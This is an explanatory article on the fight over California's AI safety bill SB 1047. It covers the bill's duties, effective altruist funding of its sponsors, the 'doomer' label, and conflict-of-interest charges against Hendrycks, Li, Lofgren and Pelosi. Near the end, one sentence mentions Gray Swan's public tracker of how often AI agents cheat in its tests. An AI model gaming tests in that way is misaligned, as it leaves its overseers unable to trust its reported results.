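# Effective altruism funding and the "doomer" label in the fight over California's SB 1047

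## The bill, its sponsors and the effective altruism movement

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, usually called SB 1047, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required companies that train these models to take reasonable care to keep them from causing or enabling mass deaths, or damage on a similar scale. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

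Many opponents of SB 1047 objected to its text, and some also objected to the people behind it. These critics said that the bill came from a network of groups funded by effective altruists, who try to work out how money and effort can do the most good. They also said that some of its backers stood to profit, and that the backers were generally "doomers", frightened of dangers that did not exist. To judge these objections, readers need to know what the bill required, including how much foresight developers had to show.

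### What the bill required

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the final text, shows that the law would have applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) would have taken on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No model known in mid-2024 was large enough to be covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the most advanced systems of the time at roughly a tenth of the threshold. The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known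 model, could cause a harm of the kind the bill addressed.

The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as any other harm of comparable gravity. Harm counted only if the model caused or "materially enabled" it, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gave the example of an expert-level synthesis of obscure virology papers, which would still count if it let someone build and release a bioweapon. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund,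 which sponsored the bill with other groups and was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

Before training began, a developer would have to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut down every copy under its control. It would also have to write a safety and security protocol stating how it would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown, and publish a redacted version. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Other clauses protected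 whistleblowers, made cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

The attorney general would have been the main enforcer. If a violation led to death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. A disaster would not by itself have proved a violation. A court would have considered whether the developer took reasonable care, including the quality of its protocol, whether staff followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

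### The assumption about foresight

These duties mostly applied before anything had gone wrong, and much of the misuse they addressed would be committed by people unconnected to the developer. They make sense only if a developer can tell in advance that its model would give real help to someone attempting a catastrophe, and can do something about it.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that liability should rest with the user who meant harm, since the developer "could not foresee, let alone block, any and all conceivable uses" of a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this objection. In his office's August 2024 press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener described the duty more narrowly, as a safety evaluation for "foreseeable risks". The two positions are less opposed than they sound. The Chamber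 was right that no company can list everything its customers will do, but a company can test whether its model writes working attack code without knowing who will attack a water system or when. The bill depended on that kind of knowledge about a few classes of very large harm.

Changes made to a model after release are a harder problem, especially for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The June draft left the original developer responsible for modified versions until someone else had put in 3 × 10^25 operations of further training, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training. It cited leaked specifications suggesting that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and OpenAI's statement that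 50 to 100 examples, or some 200,000 tokens, are enough to begin changing how a model behaves. That is a ratio of 65 million to one. The final bill still required developers to test for the effects of such changes, but Calvin explained that the original developer would be responsible for a malicious modification only if its model had materially helped the person who made it.

Successive drafts also gave developers until later to judge a model's risks and plan its tests. Until June, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by giving assurance before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, and the committee removed the exemption. A later draft required developers to specify their tests before training. The August amendments moved this deadline to before release, on the grounds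 that testing happens in rounds and a developer may not be able to plan it all at the start.

### The August amendments and the votes

The best-known amendment of August 2024 replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The older wording required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new wording set a standard for conduct instead of results, requiring developers to do what a sensible developer would do in the same position. Calvin explained that "not all potential harms could be foreseen". The sponsors therefore conceded part of the Chamber's point in their account of the final bill, but kept the duty.

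Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. It also noted that the earlier draft explicitly said reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, although several opponents wrote as if developers would have to prove every possible use safe. The new standard was already familiar to the industry. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cited the existing section of the Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care.

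Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false certifications and the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have received developers' certifications, accredited auditors and charged fees. The division's main remaining tasks went to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a board of nine. At the request of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the attorney general also lost the power to seek civil penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet led to harm or an imminent threat. In AGORA's copy of the bill, this limit applies only to civil penalties, and a separate clause allows injunctions without it, although Brookings described the change as barring any lawsuit before that point. An injunction would still have been hard to get because, according to Calvin, California courts grant one only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable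 injury.

The bill took just under a year to pass the legislature, counting from September 2023, when Wiener put forward SB 294, an "intent bill" that announced the plan without imposing duties. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a copy of the official history, shows that SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024 and passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, although the August amendments had weakened the bill.

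Sources differ on the vote counts. Ghaffary (2024) reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9 on the evening it took place, while Senator Scott Wiener's office gave it as 49 to 15. His office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* lists the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. The Assembly figures probably differ because members can add or change votes after the first tally. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, chiefly on the ground that it singled out models by size and not by how people used them. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025.

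### What a sponsor does in Sacramento

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its "author", and the "sponsor" is usually someone else, unlike in Congress, where the sponsor is a legislator. Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, explains that the sponsor is the person or group who brought the author the idea or the wording. The legislature's own glossary describes the sponsor as whoever "developed a piece of legislation" and argues for its passage. Sponsors also take on substantial work. LeBov and Micheli (2023), in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, tell lobbyists that they and their client will have to act as an "adjunct" of the legislator and staff.

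Outside groups sponsor much of the legislation that becomes law in California. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, examined bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor on 40 percent of the bills introduced and on more than 60 percent of those that became law. The practice has critics, including some in the legislature. When KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, searched 20,214 bill analyses from the 2013–2014 session, the legislator who had carried the most sponsored bills told its reporters that there was "way too little" transparency. Outside help with SB 1047 was therefore ordinary, though still open to criticism.

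SB 1047 had three co-sponsors with different backgrounds. The CAIS Action Fund was an AI safety group. Its parent, CAIS, is a research and advocacy nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, who also co-founded the AI security startup Gray Swan. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, had given CAIS millions of dollars. Encode Justice was a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur in 2020, originally to campaign against the use of algorithmic risk scores in California's bail system. Economic Security California Action worked on economic inequality and corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, scarcely mentioned catastrophe in her statement in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published. She complained of a market "dominated by a handful of corporate actors" and praised CalCompute.

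### Effective altruism and the word "doomer"

Effective altruism took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. It starts from the idea that some ways of spending a charitable dollar do many times more good than others, so donors should compare them before giving. Its adherents rank causes by how much is at stake, how few people work on the problem, and how much difference extra effort would make. Much of the early money went to things like malaria nets, where trials could measure the benefit.

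The same reasoning led part of the movement to AI, though many effective altruists still fund malaria nets. If there is a 1 percent chance that advanced AI kills everyone, the expected loss is 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, before counting future generations. In the early 2010s, only a few dozen people worked on preventing this. Effective altruists who give great weight to future generations, a view called longtermism, find the case even stronger. Critics answer that the 1 percent is a guess, and that multiplying a guess by a large enough number can make almost any cause come first. They add that this focus takes money and attention away from people whom AI harms now.

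Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. It made grants for global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI risk. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

By the time Wiener introduced SB 1047, the movement's name had become a liability, largely because of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was the movement's most famous donor and said he had gone into finance to give the money away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its customers found that billions of dollars of their deposits were gone. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in March 2024, five days before SB 1047 had its first committee hearing, a judge sentenced him to 25 years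 in prison. The frauds had nothing to do with AI policy, but they made "funded by effective altruists" sound like an accusation.

"Doomer" predates the debate over AI. In the 2000s it described people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and around 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon of a despairing young man. By 2023 it was a common jibe at anyone who thought AI might well cause human extinction, especially popular with technologists who wanted faster development. The press used milder related terms, as in the Pluribus News headline *AI 'doomsday' bill survives crucial Calif. test*. The label had some basis. In May 2023 CAIS had published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted warnings of extinction when it recommended the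 bill. But the bill itself did not mention extinction, and the signatories of the CAIS statement included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047.

### Who stood where

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig; Elon Musk; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; and the National Organization for Women. After Wiener adopted some of its amendments, Anthropic gave the bill what *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) called "measured support". The company expected that serious misuse of AI might become possible within one to three years.

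The bill's opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Several prominent AI scientists also opposed it, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. According to Kohler, Li worried mainly that nobody would build on an open model that its developer might have to switch off. Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill even though it came from their own party. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said that it dealt with "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks" and that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to write into law.

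## The claim that effective altruist money produced the bill

The argument that effective altruists were buying AI policy began in Washington, four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised Bordelon's findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on the House and Senate committees handling AI.

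The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds and finds them government placements of a year or two. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon exists because legislators had struggled to understand social media and the gig economy and were likely to struggle with AI too. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 statute lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

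Several of Bordelon's sources still called it a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, likewise argued in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had views on AI policy and ties to AI companies. It was an early backer of OpenAI, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic. The placements are good evidence of access but much weaker evidence of influence, because they do not show what the fellows advised or whether anyone listened.

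Bordelon's October investigation concerned federal policy, so it cannot show who was behind a California bill. *Catalogue of Politico Reports and Other Cited Articles*, an index on the forum LessWrong, describes the series he went on to write as an inquiry into the whole network of AI safety groups that Open Philanthropy financed. Critics told Politico in October that talk of long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies now, so on their view effective altruist money helped the industry. Nine months later, technology investors who opposed SB 1047 made the opposite complaint, that the same sort of money was behind a bill they thought would cripple the industry.

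### The claim reaches Sacramento

In June 2024, Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* connected the network to SB 1047. The article described CAIS as part of the effective altruism movement and said it had received millions from Dustin Moskovitz. It added that the Future of Life Institute, another group friendly to the movement, also supported the bill and had received millions from Elon Musk. But Semafor attributed the bill to its backers' fear that Donald Trump would return to office and cancel President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Wiener told Semafor that any president can change an executive order, whereas a statute has more force.

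The best-known version of the charge came from Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. In July, Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Tan had seen a list of effective altruist organisations supporting the bill, including some funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and had commented, "EA just doing EA things."

Brian Chau, who campaigned against the bill, wrote in his newsletter From the New World that billionaires had put hundreds of millions of dollars behind the AI safety movement, and that CAIS had swayed lawmakers with "one-sided narratives". He argued that this had worked because CAIS met almost no competition, as academics and companies had little reason to lobby legislators about AI before SB 1047. The policy analyst Dean Ball similarly wrote in August that legislators had relied on AI safety groups partly because nobody else had turned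 up.

This claim is about timing as much as money, and it is the more believable part of the case. Paying a few salaries can have a large effect when nobody else is offering a legislator a proposal. But by August 2024 companies, investors and academics had all objected, and the legislature passed the bill anyway.

Ball went further than Chau in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that CAIS had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time Wiener asked it for help, and that CAIS and its director, Dan Hendrycks, then drafted the bill "in all but name".

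### Who paid the co-sponsors

Ball's figure for the grants was, if anything, too low. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, a page in the funder's public database, lists four grants to CAIS totaling $12.5 million. Tallinn was the other large donor. His gifts appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page and in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which covers a round of grants that outside advisers recommended to him.

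| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $5,160,000 | November 2022, general support |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship and conference prizes |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $4,025,729 | April 2023, general support |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1,866,559 | October 2023, exit grant |
| Jaan Tallinn | CAIS | $1,300,000 | 2024, mostly general support |
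| Jaan Tallinn | CAIS Action Fund | $1,000,000 | 2024, general support |
| Jaan Tallinn | CAIS | $1,146,000 | Recommended in late 2024 |
| Jaan Tallinn | CAIS Action Fund | $1,621,000 | Recommended in late 2024 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Encode Justice | $50,000 | Recommended in late 2024 |

None of Open Philanthropy's four grants went to the Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. Open Philanthropy was also ending its support for the Center for AI Safety. Its *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes the last grant as about one year of operating support. Open Philanthropy made that grant four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so the money would have lasted until roughly the time of the veto.

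A defender of Open Philanthropy can fairly say that these grants were for a research charity. A critic can answer that a charity with its running costs covered is well placed to lend its expertise and its director to a lobbying arm. Open Philanthropy also knew it was paying for more than research. Its 2022 entry describes CAIS's work as technical research and building up the field, and its 2023 entries add "advocacy".

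The Action Fund began in July 2023 and took in $718,870 that year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile based on tax filings. In 2024 it raised $3.5 million, according to a copy of its tax return on the website Siviq that omits the donors' names. Tallinn's published gift of $1 million was 28 percent of that year's contributions. If by the end of the year he had also paid the full $1.6 million that his advisers recommended, he supplied about three-quarters of the contributions, although some of that money probably arrived after the veto. Tallinn has financed work on existential risk for more than a decade, and critics reasonably count him as part of the same network as Moskovitz. But he is the documented backer of the Action Fund, so Tan's remark is more accurate than the articles about Open Philanthropy.

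The other two co-sponsors fit the claim less well. Encode, which has since dropped "Justice" from its name, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its funders on its *Donate* page, alongside the Heising-Simons Foundation and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle's Archewell Foundation. It refuses money from corporations and from executives at the leading AI companies. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice* names the Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropy, as the group's initial funder. The $50,000 from Tallinn's round was about a thirtieth of what his advisers recommended for the Action Fund.

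Economic Security California Action is even harder to describe as an effective altruist group. The *Our Supporters* page of its charitable affiliate, the Economic Security Project, lists the donors of $1 million or more in 2024 as the Ballmer Group, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, and Chris Hughes with his husband, Sean Eldridge. Hughes co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz, but his philanthropy has mostly focused on economic inequality and monopoly power.

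### Who wrote the bill

CAIS helped to shape SB 1047, as sponsors in California normally do. Ball's phrase "in all but name" implies more than this, that Wiener lent his name to other people's work. His evidence is thin. Apart from the co-sponsorship, he relies on a remark by Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund, who said that CAIS set up the lobbying arm after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener". If that is right, Wiener went to CAIS for help, and grants may have paid for the people he consulted but did not create his interest.

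Supporters tell a similar story about where that interest came from. The fullest version is on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author, Scott Alexander, drew on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill. He was not a neutral source, since he had been an adviser in Tallinn's 2024 round. Alexander writes that his former girlfriend was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out her pitch in the car on the way to Wiener's office. Some months later, she heard that he had taken it to heart. Alexander also quotes the New York Times, which traced the idea to a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco where Wiener had listened to young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists in 2023.

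These stories partly support the critics. Wiener got the idea from a social world in which effective altruists were prominent, and he heard from them before most of the industry was paying attention. But that world was also part of his district. Neither story involves a grant, and an informal briefing and a few evenings of discussion are ordinary ways for a politician to pick up a cause.

At least one part of the bill came from outside the movement. Alexander credits the economic security group with CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and says that someone apparently struck a deal to combine the group's wish list with the AI safety groups' list. In a press release from Economic Security California Action (2024), Teri Olle argued that people with promising ideas in science and medicine could not afford the computing power to pursue them, an argument that does not depend on AI posing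 a risk of catastrophe.

Industry also shaped the later drafts. Wiener told Goldman that companies had hired "some excellent lobbyists" and he had accepted some of the industry's amendments and rejected others. Andrew Ng, who had also given Wiener comments, told Goldman that the changes did not address his concerns. But whatever share of the text came from CAIS in February, it was smaller after the June and August amendments.

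CAIS was founded to reduce the risk of extinction, and its involvement probably explains why the bill was about catastrophes. The funding therefore helps to explain why California debated catastrophic misuse in 2024. When critics wanted Wiener to tackle more immediate harms, he answered that other bills in the same session dealt with discrimination and deepfakes. The funding has no bearing on whether a developer can find out in advance that its model would help someone build a weapon. That depends on what tests of the model can reveal, regardless of who wrote the bill.

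### The housing grants

Ball also argued that effective altruists had won Wiener's confidence years earlier, through housing. Wiener is a leading ally of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more homes. According to Ball, Open Philanthropy was the movement's first institutional funder and had given it about $5 million by late 2023. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored SB 10, a housing bill of Wiener's that became law in 2021. Ball wrote that, given this long relationship with effective altruists, it was no surprise that Wiener shared their view of AI.

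The grants went to a campaign group, not to Wiener, who had championed its cause since at least 2018. A funder that wants more housing in California will naturally support groups that work with the state's most active legislator on housing. Ball does not identify anyone from California YIMBY or Open Philanthropy who used the housing work to raise AI with Wiener. ChatGPT, which by Ball's account set off the rush to regulate, appeared more than a year after SB 10 became law.

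A weaker version of the argument may well be true. Wiener had worked with allies of this movement for years and thought well of the results, so he may have been more willing to listen when people from the same circles came to him about AI. That would be a kind of influence, but Ball's evidence supports it only as a reasonable guess.

### What each side could spend

The Action Fund's 2024 tax return is the best measure of what the campaign for the bill cost. Siviq's copy shows a staff of four and total spending of $2.4 million, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists and $476,914 on legal fees. These sums include federal work, so they overstate what the Action Fund spent on SB 1047, but they leave out spending by the other two co-sponsors.

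There is no equivalent total for the opponents, because companies that lobby in Sacramento have to report which bills they worked on and their total spending, but not how much they spent on each bill. To give a sense of what they could afford, Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, almost 30 times the Action Fund's entire budget two years later. Most of that money had nothing to do with AI safety, and none of it paid for lobbying in California.

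In May 2024, seven months after its investigation of Horizon, Politico reported that technology giants, startups and venture capitalists were spending millions to persuade Washington that fears of an AI apocalypse were exaggerated, and that they were succeeding. This story was also about federal policy. Together, the two reports describe a much richer industry network catching up with a small one that had reached Washington earlier.

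The same thing happened in Sacramento, where more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate tally in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The tally gives a two-person startup the same weight as Google, so it is a poor guide to power, but it does show how well the opponents had organised. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had mobilised a network of AI companies, which made opposition look larger than it was among the public. Klein was not neutral. He had also once worked for the Assembly's privacy committee, which recommended the bill, and critics of the effective altruist network could have made more of that connection.

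Klein's point about the public has some support. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Few respondents can have read the bill, but the result is evidence against Ball's claim that almost nobody outside the effective altruist community wanted it.

Supporters of the bill, in turn, blamed Newsom's veto on his donors. Alexander mainly blames Ron Conway, a technology investor who rallied the industry behind Newsom when opponents tried to recall him in 2021. Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against the recall, and Alexander writes that he "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander suspects something similar of Tan and of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and refers readers to Politico's account of the veto.

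This argument resembles Ball's about housing, in which a donor helped a politician's cause and the politician did what the donor wanted years later. Alexander's version is somewhat stronger, because Conway's money helped Newsom keep his job, while Open Philanthropy's grants went to a housing campaign that Wiener supported. But Newsom may have vetoed the bill because he agreed with his donors, not because he owed them a favour, just as Wiener may have agreed with CAIS. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress predicted the veto in Pluribus News, reasoning that Newsom saw the technology industry as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy.

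## Charges of private interest on both sides

In the fight over SB 1047, each side pointed to people on the other who might gain personally from the bill's success or failure, and suggested that this explained their views.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

On 16 July 2024 the company Gray Swan announced that it would sell tools for making AI models safer. Three days later Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, pointed out that Gray Swan's co-founders included Dan Hendrycks, director of CAIS, whose lobbying arm was co-sponsoring SB 1047.

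In the article, Brandon Gorrell wrote that Wiener contacted CAIS about regulating AI, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor his bill, which it wrote "in all but name". The bill required outside audits of the largest models, and Gorrell argued that Gray Swan's first products, Shade and Cygnet, looked well placed to supply the safety tests and data that companies would need. In his view, Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped to create, and could gain power over the whole industry if Gray Swan's tests became the accepted way to show that a model was safe.

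Hendrycks certainly promoted the bill. He posted a detailed defence of it soon after Wiener introduced it, and he testified for it before a legislative committee on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan launched publicly. The claim about who wrote the bill is weaker. Gorrell himself quoted Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund, who had told a podcast in May that the sponsors gave technical advice but "ultimately Wiener and his staff made the final call".

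Pirate Wires also had to correct the article. The first version said that the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill then proposed, could designate the outside auditors. The corrected version said only that the bill allowed outside audits. The error had made the charge look worse, because an office that chose the auditors could have steered work to a favoured company.

Hendrycks replied on X that the bill called for audits like those of the accountancy firm PwC, in which an auditor would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" and would not judge whether the testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he was not involved in any work of that kind. Gorrell answered that the auditors would still need data, which a tool like Shade could collect. Gray Swan could therefore sell to the companies being audited without doing audits itself.

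Gorrell had the stronger argument. The bill's testing requirements could have created demand for tools like Shade no matter who did the audits, and Hendrycks's reply did not address that. But the demand might have been small. The bill did not yet cover any existing model, and a company that could afford to train a covered model could probably afford to develop its own tests.

Hendrycks's distinction is also awkward for the bill's supporters. If auditors had only checked that a developer followed its plan, they would not have assessed whether the plan could detect a dangerous ability. The developer would have judged that itself, and a court might have reviewed its judgment after something went wrong.

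On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047, that it would not become a compliance auditor, and that its business model did not depend on the bill. It aimed to sell to AI developers of every size. It also said that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten values the shares he gave up at about $20 million, although any valuation of a company launched nine days before the statement is partly a guess.

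After divesting, Hendrycks no longer stood to make money from Gray Swan if the bill passed. His decision is also some evidence that he did not back the bill for profit, since someone who did would have done better to keep the shares and drop the bill. But he held the stake while promoting the bill, and Gorrell does not report whether he told the committee about it. He also kept advising the company, so divesting did not resolve the complaint about influence.

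His later jobs fit the more generous reading. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reports that he advised Musk's AI company for $1 a year and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, for $12, with no equity in either. Gray Swan evidently did not need SB 1047 to stay in business. It is still testing AI systems in 2026, and in December it launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat in its tests.

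### Fei-Fei Li and Zoe Lofgren

Supporters of the bill made similar charges against its opponents. Fei-Fei Li had attacked SB 1047 in Fortune. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's billion-dollar AI startup and that the article did not disclose this. Andreessen Horowitz was running the most intense campaign against the bill, and Lovely thought Li's article repeated the firm's arguments.

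The omission mattered because the article circulated widely. Nancy Pelosi cited it in her statement against the bill, according to a Guardian column that Encode republished. On the day of the veto, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom named Li in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) as one of three experts who would help lead the state's work on AI safeguards. The others were Tino Cuéllar, who sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

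Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, found it ironic that Newsom had given this job to outspoken opponents of the bill. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a Politico article by White and Korte (2024), reports Li's reply that it would be just as ironic to write safeguards without the people who build AI, including academics and startup founders. She added that if their involvement was a conflict of interest, so was that of the leaders of large technology companies, who had "the biggest seat at the table".

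This is a reasonable defence of her place on the panel, since most experts on advanced AI have ties to the industry. But it does not explain why the Fortune article left out her investor. A sentence at the end naming the investor would have let readers judge for themselves.

Lovely wrote that Representative Zoe Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. The Guardian column's larger figure, more than $4 million, was a combined career total for Lofgren and two other California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Google was the largest source, at nearly $1 million for the three. Companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, so such totals normally combine donations from employees and company political committees.

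After reporters discovered the daughter's job in 2021, a watchdog group asked Pelosi to negotiate Lofgren's withdrawal from her roles overseeing competition law. Eshoo and Khanna defended Lofgren, and she kept the roles. Neither Lovely nor the Guardian column quotes a reply from Lofgren to the charge over SB 1047. Her district covers much of Silicon Valley, so she would have heard from many people who disliked the bill even if none had given her money.

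The Guardian column raised Pelosi's finances too. Her husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her spokesperson replied that Pelosi herself "does not own any stocks" and had no part in the trades.

### Comparing the interests

A private interest is more troubling when it is undisclosed or large. It also matters whether the person's gain depended on the bill's outcome.

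| Person | Interest | Disclosed? | Size | Link to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Shares in Gray Swan | Publicly known two weeks after he testified | About $20 million, on Astral Codex Ten's estimate | Might have brought customers |
| Li | AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz | Not in Fortune | Startup worth about $1 billion; her share not reported | Applied only if the startup trained a very large model |
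| Lofgren | Technology donors; daughter at Google | Donations on public record; press reported the job in 2021 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations | Would have regulated Google's largest models |
| Pelosi | Husband's technology shares | In her 2023 financial disclosure | $16–80 million | Small next to the companies' other business |

Hendrycks had the most direct link to the bill, and he is the only one of the four known to have given up his interest in response to criticism. Li's case is the clearest failure to disclose, though her own gain from a veto is hard to identify. Her investor, Andreessen Horowitz, had more at stake. Lovely noted that the firm spoke for small startups while it held investments in OpenAI and Facebook, whose future models the bill might well have covered.

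All four may have believed what they said. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may well found a safety company, and someone who thinks it is mostly beneficial may well found or invest in a startup. A financial interest is a reason to check a person's claims more carefully, and the claims in this dispute could be checked. The text of the bill shows whether it would have burdened small startups, and experiments can show whether a model helps people make weapons.

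### The accusations of October 2025

On 14 October 2025, a year after the veto, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or one company in it, bends the rules to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups.

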